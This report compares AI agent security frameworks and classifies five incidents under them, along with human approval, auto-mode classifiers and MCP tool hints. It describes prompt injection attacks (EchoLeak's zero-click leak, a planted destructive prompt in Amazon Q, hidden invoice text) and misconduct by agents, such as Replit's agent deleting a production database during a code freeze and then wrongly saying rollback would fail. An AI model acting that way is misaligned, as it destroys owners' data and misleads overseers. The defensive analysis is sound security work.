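The Amazon attack had all three properties, so the rule would have required supervision. The prompt came from an outsider (A), the files and cloud resources fall under B, and changing state is enough for C. Security Boulevard wrongly counts only two properties, because the attack aimed to destroy data without sending anything out. The rule would still have been difficult to apply in practice, because the prompt arrived inside Amazon's own extension, which a team would probably have classified as trusted.

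The Replit incident of July 2025 is a better example. The agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. No attacker was involved. Meta's rule allows an agent that reads only trusted input to have both B and C, so an agent could comply fully and still delete a database. Meta lists agent mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges as outside the rule, and calls the rule a supplement to least privilege. The incident therefore shows a problem with using the rule as a company's whole policy more than a problem with the rule itself.

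Noma proposes governing capabilities, autonomy and permissions instead. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) says the proposal builds on OWASP's 2025 Excessive Agency entry, and the three headings closely match OWASP's root causes. Noma adds that the three multiply each other, so an agent with broad capabilities remains manageable if a person approves nearly everything it does, but this holds only if the approvals stop harmful actions.

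### AWS's four scopes

AWS, in *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025, grades whole systems. It distinguishes agency, the range of actions a system can and may take, from autonomy, the degree to which it decides and acts without a person. OWASP's "excessive agency" covers both, since excessive autonomy is one of its root causes. AWS explains its four scopes with a calendar assistant:

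| Scope | Who starts the task | Can the agent change anything? | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | A person | No | It finds free times, and the user books the meeting |
| 2. Prescribed agency | A person | Only after human approval | It suggests a time and sends the invitation once the user agrees |
| 3. Supervised agency | A person | Yes, without approval | It books the best time itself |
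| 4. Full agency | The agent | Yes, without approval | It sees in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the session |

In AWS's model, Scope 1 systems are read-only, and systems from Scope 2 up can change state. The step from Scope 2 to Scope 3 probably matters more for safety, because a person no longer checks each change before it happens. Google labels individual actions as read-only or state-changing, whereas AWS assigns a scope to the whole agent, so a single tool that can write without approval moves an agent out of the first two scopes.

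The recommended controls become stricter as the scope rises. In Scope 2, AWS recommends signed approvals that expire. In Scope 3, it recommends limits set before the task begins, live monitoring and automatic kill switches. Scope 4 adds automated responses to unusual behaviour and a human override that the agent cannot tamper with. AWS's reference page for the matrix, *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, also mentions rollback (undoing a change) and compensation (offsetting a change with another, such as refunding a wrong charge).

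AWS defines agency and autonomy separately, but both increase together across its four scopes, from none to full, so some agents don't fit. AWS mentions an agent that can take many actions but needs approval for each. The approval puts it in Scope 2, which is supposed to have limited agency. An agent that empties one temporary folder whenever the disk fills up starts its own work, as in Scope 4, but can do very little damage. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposed a version with more dimensions, but AWS's reference page still uses the original four scopes.

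The scope number also doesn't show how much harm an action could do. Booking a meeting and paying a supplier both belong in Scope 3 if a person starts the task and nobody approves the action. A low scope doesn't rule out leaks either. The Scope 1 assistant can read a colleague's calendar, so it could reveal a medical appointment without changing anything.

AWS considers the stakes of an agent's actions in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises its response to NIST's January 2026 request for advice. AWS recommends that a person make the final decision before an agent modifies high-value production data, starts a financial transaction or sends sensitive information externally. Unlike the examples in Google's paper, this list includes leaks.

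AWS recommends reducing supervision as an agent performs reliably at a particular kind of operation, so that people don't start approving its actions reflexively. The decision is based on records of what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the results are good for long enough, review afterwards replaces approval in advance, and eventually the agent gets full autonomy for that operation. Some limits stay permanently because a mistake would have unacceptable consequences.

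A reviewer who approves everything will always agree with the agent, so agreement means little unless the company also checks the outcomes. Rare errors also take a long time to appear. Even 300 correct recommendations in a row are compatible with an error rate of about 1%, and they are weak evidence of what happens when an attacker supplies the input.

### The same agent under each model

The models differ on an agent that can delete its owner's private files but cannot send anything out. The last row shows the opposite case, an agent that can leak data but cannot change anything. In every row, a person starts the task.

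| Agent | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes without approval and reads strangers' documents | Incomplete | All three properties, so it needs supervision | Scope 3 |
| Deletes without approval and reads only trusted text | Incomplete | B and C, which Meta permits | Scope 3 |
| Deletes only after approval and reads strangers' documents | Incomplete | Permitted, because a person supervises it | Scope 2 |
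| Reads private files and strangers' documents, and can open any web address | Complete | All three properties, so it needs supervision | Scope 1, if it follows fixed steps |

The trifecta classifies all three deleting agents the same way, so it does not capture the danger of a harmful write that leaks nothing. AWS's matrix shows whether a person checks each deletion, but it puts an agent that reads strangers' documents in the same scope as one that doesn't. It also puts the leaking agent in its lowest scope.

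Meta's rule is the only one of the three that flags both the first agent and the last. It treats changing state and communicating as one property, so a developer cannot satisfy the rule by blocking outgoing messages and leaving a delete function in place. But a "C" on a review form doesn't show whether the agent can delete files, send mail or both, and those abilities need different controls. The rule also permits the second agent, which could delete everything by mistake. A team could use AWS's matrix to find agents like this and Meta's rule to find those an attacker could exploit.

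### Surveys and tests

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether agents built according to any of these models cause less harm. The AI Risk Quadrant, an independent assessment of 100 agents in use, found the trifecta in 98 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026). The assessment widened the third capability from communication to "outbound actions". Because nearly every agent met this definition, it is a poor way to decide which ones to fix first.

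The assessment found that the ability to execute tools accounted for 76% of the variation in "blast radius", the amount of damage an agent could do. The researchers assigned the blast radius scores themselves, so some of this relationship may come from their scoring method. They also judged that 38% of the agents could complete irreversible actions before any monitoring was likely to respond, which would make a kill switch useless for those actions.

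Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and Skills (written instructions that an agent loads for a task). The most common of Noma's eight risky capabilities was changing state or data, found in 60% of the servers and 57% of the Skills, according to Security Boulevard. Noma treats this capability as the potential for irreversible damage, which is too broad because some changes, such as adding a calendar entry, are easy to undo.

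The most useful tests concern human approval, which both Meta and AWS rely on. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid developers worked with an AI coding agent, and the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% of participants refused it. Unlike the overall approval rate that Maccherone cited, this figure directly measures how often people catch harmful requests. Developers in a paid study may take less care than they would with their own files, and people who see few requests may read them more closely. Even so, the result weakens the case for any design that depends on approval alone.

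Anthropic's alternative is Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow an action. It would have blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate evaluation, the outside company Trajectory Labs made 720 indirect prompt injection attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Given this strong result, auto mode might qualify as the other "reliable means of validation" that Meta allows.

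Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but wants more independent confirmation. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper, defeated 12 defences by repeatedly adjusting its attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Willison also describes an attack that auto mode might miss, in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package before testing. The command looks like ordinary setup work, but the second package steals data. Willison still prefers to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that would cause harm if an attack succeeded.

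## Five cases classified under each scheme

People often first need one of these schemes when they have to choose a category for an incident report. The five cases below, four real and one invented, differ in what harm occurred and in whether an attacker caused it.

### The cases

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a company's mail and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything. They told Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several defences in turn, including Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Microsoft says no attacker used the flaw to reach sensitive data (Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's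 own default configuration exposed users*).

The second case is the destructive prompt that someone planted in Amazon's Q coding extension in July 2025. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with inappropriately broad permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it. Users downloaded this version, and its commands put their files and cloud resources at risk, according to the security vendor Nudge Security. AWS found that a syntax error kept the code from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's systems.

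The same month, software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent when it deleted the production database during a code freeze. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin a rollback would not work, but that he recovered the data manually. Most of the story comes from Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database.

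Anthropic reported the fourth case in October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip didn't destroy or leak anything, and it was marked as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to an October 2026 Fortune article.

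The fifth case is invented and extends the earlier example of a false bank account number. Text hidden in an invoice makes a bookkeeping agent replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's, and nobody has to approve the edit.

### The classification

Most of the cases fit several entries in the same scheme. The table gives the entry that comes closest to describing the harm, or the cause if no entry describes the harm. It classifies the Amazon case as if the code had run.

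A label is specific if its definition shows what kind of harm occurred, such as a leak or a deletion, and general if it could apply equally to a leak and a change. Specific labels appear in bold. The Rule of Two has no categories, so "flagged" counts as a general label and "permitted" counts as no label.

| Scheme | EchoLeak | Amazon Q | Replit | False tip | Bank details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
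| OWASP's LLM list (2026) | **Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02)** | Supply Chain (LLM04) | Excessive Agency (LLM03) | Excessive Agency (LLM03) | Excessive Agency (LLM03) |
| OWASP's agent list | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) | Rogue Agents (ASI10) | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) |
| MITRE ATLAS | **LLM Response Rendering (T0077)** | **Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101)** | None | None | Financial Harm, part of External Harms (T0048) |
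| Google | **Sensitive data disclosure** | Rogue action | Rogue action | Rogue action | Rogue action |
| Microsoft | Cross-domain prompt injection | Agentic supply chain compromise | Excessive agency | Excessive agency | Cross-domain prompt injection |
| Rule of Two | Flagged | Flagged | Permitted (B and C) | Permitted (A and C) | Flagged |

EchoLeak has a specific label in only three of the six schemes, so they don't all appear to be built around data theft. There is more support for the suspicion that they cover other harms less specifically, because the accident and the altered bank details never get a specific label. Of the 30 cells, four contain a specific label, 22 a general one and four none.

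### The leak

OWASP's agent list has no entry for leaks, so EchoLeak has to be classified by its cause. Goal hijacking fits because the email changed what Copilot was doing. Tool misuse fits less well because EchoLeak doesn't appear to have needed a tool to send the data, although several of OWASP's examples for that entry are leaks. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls it an extended variant of a familiar attack in which the model puts private data into a link's address and the data leaves when somebody clicks. EchoLeak worked without a click, so the user's software must have requested the address automatically, as it does when loading images.

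Because of the same detail, this case belongs under MITRE ATLAS's entry for rendered responses rather than its entry for exfiltration through an agent's tools.

Microsoft's taxonomy has no general failure mode for leaking customer data, and none of its eight effects is a leak. The closest label for EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft's own Copilot, is therefore the method of attack. Version 2.0 came out a year after EchoLeak became public, but the only type of disclosure it added concerns information about the agent itself. A reviewer could write "agent action abuse" in the effects column, but that label would also apply if the email had made Copilot delete something.

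Google's cell is open to dispute. The first rogue action in the paper by Díaz and colleagues is a malicious email that makes an agent leak the user's data, which is almost exactly what happened here. But Google also lists under disclosure the opening of a web address that contains private data, which is how the data got out. Both labels are correct, but disclosure describes the harm better.

OWASP's LLM list has more than one entry for a leak like this. Sensitive Information Disclosure covers the harm, and Improper Output Handling covers the automatic request that carried the data out. Hidden Context Exposure covers extracting instructions and other material that the application gives the model but does not show the user. It would have applied if Copilot had revealed its own instructions instead of a customer's mail. The list has only one entry for harmful actions, Excessive Agency, which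 also covers leaks.

### The planted instruction

Supply Chain fits the Amazon case better than Excessive Agency does, though it covers only how the code arrived. The planted code was meant to launch its own agent on the victim's machine to delete files and cloud resources. The attacker, rather than a careless developer, would have decided what that agent did. AWS describes an excessive permission, but it belonged to a token used to build the extension, not to anything an LLM controlled.

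OWASP's documents give this incident two labels, supply chain attack and tool misuse. Supply chain attack fits better because tool misuse requires an agent that is already using a legitimate tool, and no agent started in this incident.

Only ATLAS has a specific label, but even that describes what the attacker intended, since nothing was destroyed. Google's "rogue action" also describes the intention, because the agent never ran.

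The ordinary severity score for software flaws handles the case better than most of these schemes. Stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0* lists the flaw's impact as "none" for confidentiality, "low" for integrity and "none" for availability. These ratings show that the flaw was not a leak. The integrity and availability ratings presumably reflect the syntax error, since deleting a customer's cloud resources would have damaged both. The record also classifies the weakness as embedded malicious code, so it shows the cause and the harm separately.

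### The accident

In OWASP's LLM list, Replit's agent is a clear case of Excessive Agency, which doesn't require an attacker. Masad's statement points to excessive permissions as a root cause, since an agent doing development work should not have been able to delete production data. The agent probably also had excessive autonomy, because the deletion went through during the freeze, which suggests that nothing outside the model enforced the freeze on that database.

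A second entry, Misinformation, also applies because the agent then gave a wrong answer about the rollback. If Lemkin had believed it, a recoverable loss might have become permanent. An incident report with only one category field could record only one of these two failures.

The agent list offers three candidates:

- **Rogue Agents (ASI10)** is the entry that Sotiropoulos and colleagues use this incident to illustrate.
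- **Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05)** fits because the agent reportedly ran unauthorized commands. Berenstein's example for that entry, in which unreviewed commands delete live production data, is nearly the same story.
- **Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02)** names the deletion of valuable data in its scope statement.

The table uses ASI10 because the agent ignored the freeze and then gave wrong information about recovery, which is more a pattern of conduct than a single bad call. Choosing either of the other two entries would not be wrong, and the result would be the same because all three can cover leaks as well as deletions.

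Under Microsoft's taxonomy, the case could be either excessive agency or misinterpretation of instructions. Misinterpretation fits a vague request such as "get rid of it", but Lemkin's freeze was explicit, so an innocent misreading is unlikely. The agent also wrote that it had violated instructions not to proceed without approval, though an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

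ATLAS has no entry for this case because no adversary was involved. The Rule of Two permits the agent because, as far as anyone has reported, the agent had not read anything from an untrusted source. These two "none" results are consistent with what MITRE and Meta set out to do.

### The false tip

The tip is hard to classify because it did little beyond adding one false statement to a police inbox. There were none of the usual signs of a security incident, such as missing files or stolen records.

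In OWASP's LLM list, Excessive Agency applies because the model was able to submit the form without an effective check. Misinformation doesn't apply, even though the tip was untrue, because Respan explains that the risk in that entry is "that something downstream trusts it", and the tip was marked as spam. If a detective had spent a week on the tip, both entries would apply.

Classification is easiest under Google's scheme, because its agent map treats any unintended action as a rogue action. But the label is broad, covering both an email to the wrong person and the deletion of every database.

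Under Microsoft's scheme, the failure mode is excessive agency, and the effect is "impact outside the intended environment", because a model at an AI company filed a report with a city's police. That effect is the only label in the six schemes that captures what was unusual about the harm, which fell on an institution that had nothing to do with the agent. But Microsoft does not link the effect to any failure mode, so a reader who starts from "excessive agency" will not be directed to it.

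The Rule of Two result depends on whether the model had access to private data or to systems that mattered to its user (B). It could submit forms (C) and presumably read pages that anyone might have written (A). Without B, Meta's rule permits it to run unsupervised. The police would care about the tip, but that doesn't count toward B, which concerns the security of the agent's user. With B, the rule would flag the model, though for reasons unrelated to the tip.

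### The altered record

The bookkeeping agent has a label in every scheme, but none of them indicates that a record is now false.

Excessive Agency applies because nobody checks the edits. Suppose the company did require approval, and a clerk approved the new account number along with 30 other routine updates. The agent would still need its editing function and permissions, and a person would have confirmed the action, so none of OWASP's three root causes would clearly apply. The case would then fall only under Prompt Injection, which describes how the attack began.

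Data and Model Poisoning is another candidate in the LLM list for the bank account case. According to Respan, poisoning can now happen anywhere data is ingested, transformed, retrieved or reused, and it is hard to catch because the system usually keeps working. The entry concerns data that affects what a model does, so whether it applies could depend on who or what uses the false number. If a second AI agent looks up the number and pays the invoice, the entry fits that second step reasonably well, but if a person or an ordinary payment program uses it, no model has been poisoned.

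ATLAS has a similar problem with timing. Financial Harm applies once the company has paid the attacker, which might be a month after the edit. Before then, the only suitable label is the general technique for getting an agent to call its tools, although that is when finding the false number would do the most good.

This case deserves less weight than the others because it was constructed to test a suspected gap and was therefore likely to reveal one. It shows that the gap exists, but not how often agents falsify records.

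### Separating the harm from the attacker

Unlike the Replit incident, EchoLeak was a leak, and someone engineered it. Either difference could explain why EchoLeak has more specific labels. Google's example of an agent that emails private information to the wrong Mike helps to separate the two explanations, because it is a leak without an attacker. The example fits disclosure in OWASP's LLM list and meets Google's definition of disclosure, although Google files it under rogue actions. No other scheme has a specific label for it.

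| Number of specific labels out of six | Leak | Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 3 (EchoLeak) | 1 (Amazon Q) |
| No attacker | 2 (the wrong Mike) | 0 (Replit) |

With or without an attacker, a leak gets two specific labels that a deletion does not, one from OWASP's LLM list and one from Google. Both schemes name leaks but put other harms under broad headings. An attacker adds one label in each column, always from ATLAS, which names both theft and destruction but applies only when there is an adversary.

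Counting "rogue action" as general is the most debatable choice. Chuvakin's examples separate rogue actions from disclosure, so a reader relying only on them could take the label to mean a harmful change. Financial Harm could also count as specific, since it names a kind of loss. With both changes, the Amazon and bank account cases would each have two specific labels, and the Replit and tip cases would each have one. EchoLeak would still have the most, with three, but its lead would be much smaller. "Rogue action" would still not distinguish a deleted database from a false tip.

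### OWASP's own mapping

OWASP also compares schemes, by linking its entries to other organisations' frameworks. In the 2025 edition of the LLM list, each entry had its own set of links. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition replaces these with one appendix, which maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and specifies the version of each framework. The nine are not all the same kind of document:

| Kind of framework | Frameworks in the appendix |
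|---|---|
| Attack techniques | MITRE ATLAS, MITRE ATT&CK |
| Types of software weakness | MITRE CWE |
| Lists of risks | OWASP's agent list, OWASP's GenAI Data Security |
| Guidance on managing risk | NIST AI 600-1, NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
| Controls | Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix |
| Severity scoring | OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System |

A link therefore means something different in each column. A link from Excessive Agency to a list of controls identifies possible remedies, and one to a scoring system provides a way to rate a flaw's severity. Neither implies that the linked framework contains the same risk.

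Of the schemes in the table of cases, only ATLAS and the agent list also appear in the appendix, so companies that use Google's, Microsoft's or Meta's scheme have to work out their own equivalents for Excessive Agency.

The case results support the link between Excessive Agency and the agent list. Three of the five cases fall under Excessive Agency, and all three also have an entry in the agent list. Replit's agent belongs under Rogue Agents and the other two under Tool Misuse, so a mapping from Excessive Agency to only one of these entries would misclassify at least one of them. It is safer to read both lists, as OWASP advises.

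OWASP links Excessive Agency to ATLAS, but ATLAS has no entry for two of the same three cases and only a general one for the third. This is true whichever techniques OWASP links, because every ATLAS technique involves an adversary, which OWASP's definition doesn't require. The mapping can be entirely correct about attacks and still omit accidents. A compliance officer who sees ATLAS techniques listed beside Excessive Agency could easily conclude that testing for those techniques tests for the whole risk, although it would not have tested for what happened to Lemkin's database.

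Mapping from ATLAS to OWASP can also lead to the wrong category. The Amazon case matches a precise ATLAS technique, data destruction through an agent's tool, whose obvious counterpart in OWASP's LLM list is Excessive Agency. But the incident fits Supply Chain better, because the failure was in how Amazon built and released the extension. A reader who relied on the mapping would review the coding assistant's permissions rather than the release process.

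Fixing the versions is sensible because the references keep their meaning when another organisation renumbers its entries, but the mapping becomes outdated. A mapping fixed in October 2025 could have linked Excessive Agency to MITRE's entry for theft through an agent's tools, but not to the one for destruction, which MITRE added that November. That mapping would have made the risk look like a problem of stolen data.

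A month after the new list, OWASP published a larger comparison, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act. OWASP suggests using it to find gaps in coverage. It should be good at finding known vulnerabilities for which a company's chosen framework has no control. It is less suited to finding harms that the four lists do not name, because it starts from those lists. For example, the false bank account number has no entry of its own in the LLM list or the agent list. Those two lists could represent it only through a broader entry such as Excessive Agency, and the controls linked to that entry might not involve checking whether records are true.

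### Other comparisons of coverage

No published academic study appears to classify the same incidents under all these schemes. Reddy and Gujral examine EchoLeak in much more depth than any of the schemes do, but they study only that attack and don't assess how well taxonomies cover such incidents.

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) assesses which areas other frameworks cover. It criticises ATLAS and OWASP's lists for limitations in how they cover the life cycle of an AI system, agents, and the connection between harmful content and attacks. The report also introduces Cisco's own framework, so Cisco has an interest in finding the others incomplete.

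The five cases only partly support the criticism about agents. OWASP's two lists have a label for every case, and ATLAS has one for each of the three that involve an attack, but most of these labels are too broad to show what went wrong. A missing entry is a defect only if the publisher meant to cover that kind of case. MITRE did not mean ATLAS to cover accidents, and Cisco points out that NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, AI 100-2, is explicitly not meant to be exhaustive.

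*Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an unofficial guide to combining the schemes, recommends OWASP's lists for what can go wrong, ATLAS for how adversaries cause it, and NIST's risk framework for how an organisation should manage the risks. It concludes that together they give a complete picture. The combination works well for EchoLeak because OWASP identifies the harm and ATLAS identifies the method. For Replit's agent, ATLAS adds nothing, and OWASP's label does not show that a database was deleted. Adding frameworks helps only if one of them identifies the harm that the others leave out.

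## Which controls the schemes recommend, and what they leave out

A vague label does less harm if the controls recommended with it would have stopped the incident anyway. The table compares the schemes' advice on five questions that matter especially for harmful actions.

| Scheme | Does it separate reading from writing? | Which actions need approval? | Does it recommend undo, backup or staging? | Does it cover mistakes with no attacker? | Does it rate damage to integrity separately? |
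|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's LLM list | Yes, in tools and permissions | High-impact ones, such as deleting a user's documents | Not among the ten measures of 2025 | Yes | Only through a separate scoring system |
| OWASP's agent lists | Through limits on each tool | Destructive or high-impact calls | A dry run before approval | Yes | Only through the same system |
| MITRE ATLAS | In its techniques more than its mitigations | Those with serious consequences | Only for the agent's own memory | No | No, it rates maturity |
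| Google | Yes, with a label on every action | Critical or irreversible ones, or any change to user data, depending on the document | Not among its three principles | Yes | Only in its bug bounties |
| Microsoft | It sorts actions by reversibility instead | The strictest approval is for actions that are hard to reverse | It uses reversibility to set the level of approval | Yes | No, it does not score failures |
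| Lethal trifecta | No | None in particular | No | No | No |
| Rule of Two | No, it groups changes with communication | Any, if the agent has all three properties | No | No | No |
| AWS | Yes, Scope 1 is read-only | Changes to high-value production data, financial transactions, sending out sensitive data | Rollback and compensation | Yes | No, a scope is not a severity |

The schemes agree most about approval and least about repair, meaning reversing or offsetting a change to the owner's data. AWS is the only publisher in the table that clearly recommends repair.

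The schemes agree only loosely on approval, because "high-impact" and "irreversible" can describe different actions. When the bookkeeping agent replaces a supplier's bank account number, an administrator can change it back in seconds, so a team that ranks actions by reversibility might put the edit in its lowest tier. The payment that follows is much harder to reverse. A team has to consider what people will do with a record as well as how easily someone can restore it.

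Three of the schemes leave out accidents, which can happen in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else.

In August 2026, MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, left gaps in ATLAS unfilled, listing no defences for data destruction through an agent's tools. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through the things an attack touches, such as files or network traffic, and MITRE had not defined any of these for this attack. The pages for *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* and *AI Agent Tool Invocation* lacked both too, and MITRE invited contributions on all three. Linking data destruction to files and databases would presumably bring in the defences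 that D3FEND already has for them.

### Why defences against leaks miss harmful writes

Many defences against data theft work at the point where information leaves a system. An output filter searches outgoing text for secrets, a destination block stops connections to unapproved addresses, and redaction removes sensitive details before the model or an outsider can see them.

None of these would stop the bookkeeping agent. Its request contains no company secret, because the attacker supplied the new account number. The request goes to the company's own accounting system, which must be an approved destination for the agent to work. Redacting the old number would not prevent the agent from writing a new one.

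| Control | An agent emails out a customer list | An agent changes a supplier's bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Stops it if the filter recognises the data | No effect |
| Approved destinations only | Stops it | No effect |
| Redaction | Leaves less to steal | No effect |
| Removing tools the job doesn't need | Stops it if the job needs no email | Stops it if the job needs no editing |
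| Narrower permissions | Expose fewer customers | Stop it if the agent cannot edit that field |
| Checking arguments outside the model | Stops it if the recipient must be on a list | Stops it if the number must match one the supplier has confirmed |
| Human approval | Stops it if the person notices | Stops it if the person checks the number |
| Logging | Shows what leaked | Shows the old number, so someone can restore it |

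The first three controls protect only against the leak, while the other five help with both harms. Argument checks have to be different for each harm, though, because checking recipients against an approved list doesn't verify that a bank account number is correct.

An absolute rule is also easier to write against leaks than against destructive commands. Claude Code's auto mode should never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside service. It treats destructive commands more individually. For example, auto mode receives the current state of the project before a command that could discard unsaved work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This difference makes sense for a coding agent, which often overwrites files but seldom needs to publish a secret.

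Rate limits help against both harms, but only when the damage takes many calls. Suppose a refund agent can make 20 refunds an hour, and staff notice an attack after two hours:

| Attack | Loss with no limit | Loss with 20 refunds an hour | Loss with an added cap of $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 refunds of $40 | $20,000 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| One refund of $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

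The limit on calls restricts the small refunds but doesn't stop the large one, which takes only one call. The dollar cap prevents even an attacker who knows the rules from taking more than $2,000 in two hours. But replacing a bank account number is a single call with no amount to count toward the cap, so it passes both limits.

### Scoring a leak and a change with AIVSS

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) does rate integrity separately. It starts from a Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) score, the usual 0-to-10 measure of how severe a software flaw is. CVSS 4.0 separately rates confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in other systems that the damage reaches. AIVSS was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026, according to the security vendor Spektion.

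OWASP then raises the score according to how much power the agent has:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the scores for ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools and memory, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 0.97 by default, on the assumption that someone has shown the attack to work. The mitigation factor runs from 1.0 for weak or absent safeguards down to 0.67 for strong ones.

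Two invented examples show which factors affect the formula's result. In one, a read-only assistant leaks private mail through an automatically loaded image. In the other, the bookkeeping agent changes the supplier's bank details. In both examples, an outsider can easily attack the agent over the internet without a login or any action by a user, and the direct damage stays within one system. The leak gets a "high" rating only for confidentiality, and the change to the bank details only for integrity.

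| | Leaked mail | Changed bank details |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 score | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tools | 0 | 0.5 |
| The other eight factors together (assumed equal) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Factor sum | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Uplift | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| AIVSS score with weak safeguards | 9.1 | 9.3 |

CVSS rates the two harms as equally severe. The scores differ by 0.2 only because the bookkeeping agent can write, and can do so without approval. This difference has no practical effect, because both scores fall in the "critical" band and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent.

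The assessor's opinion of the safeguards affects the score much more. If the company makes a clerk approve every edit, autonomy falls to 0, but the bookkeeping agent's score drops only to 9.1. If the assessor also counts this review as a "partial" mitigation, the factor of 0.83 lowers the score to 7.6. Whether the review deserves that credit depends on how carefully the clerk reads the edits, which the formula cannot measure.

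One of OWASP's examples is a severe incident in which no data leaks. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts down a city's supply. The confidentiality rating is "none" and the CVSS score is 6.9, but AIVSS raises the score to 9.2 because of the agent's autonomy, tools and other features. A team that uses AIVSS is therefore unlikely to dismiss an incident just because nobody stole data.

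The system has two weaknesses in rating harmful actions. None of the ten factors covers reversibility, so an agent that deletes files gets the same factor sum whether or not the files are backed up. CVSS also rates how an attacker reaches the flaw, but some harmful actions involve no attacker. For example, OWASP's catalogue of risks includes an agent that takes "clear cache" as an instruction to delete the computer's root directory, which could happen after a user's innocent request.

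### Tool hints in the Model Context Protocol

Separating reads from writes requires knowing which tools do which. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server (the program that offers the tools) attach four hints to each one. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's own blog, gives their meanings and defaults:

| Hint | What it tells the client | Assumption if the hint is missing |
|---|---|---|
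| Read-only | The tool doesn't modify its environment | It may modify things |
| Destructive | Its changes can delete or overwrite, as opposed to only adding | It may be destructive |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | Repeating it may not be safe |
| Open-world | It deals with outside systems | It does |

The idempotent hint helps the client decide whether to retry a failed call. It is easy to misread as a safety label, but it doesn't show whether the first call was a good idea. A delete tool can be idempotent, because deleting a particular file twice has the same result as deleting it once. A refund tool isn't idempotent if calling it twice pays the customer twice.

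"Destructive" also has a narrow meaning. Sending an email adds a message without overwriting anything, so a server could accurately mark its email tool as non-destructive, even though nobody can reliably unsend the message.

A client is the software that connects to the server on the user's behalf. It might use the hints to decide when to ask the user, for example by skipping the prompt for read-only tools. But a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files, and a client that relied on the hint would not ask first. While the proposal was still under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The project kept the hints but required clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers,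 goes further and says clients should never base decisions about tools on an unknown server's hints.

Ignoring the hints does little to reduce safety, because the client falls back on the cautious defaults and prompts the user more often. A company can reasonably believe the hints on servers it runs itself. Most clients, however, trust any server that a user has installed. The fake Postmark tool shows why this is dangerous, since the attacker added the blind copies after users had installed it.

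The hints have had little effect in practice so far. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that call such tools. A hint that a tool is destructive did not change the default behaviour of 39 of them.

The hints also can't express how a mistake could be put right. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a five-level scale of reversibility, with a middle level for changes that someone can offset but not fully reverse. Converting the hints to this scale gave a different level from the paper's draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. The draft ratings are uncertain, so these differences don't show that the hints are wrong for a quarter of tools. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance,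 only 75 stayed the same.

### Approval in practice

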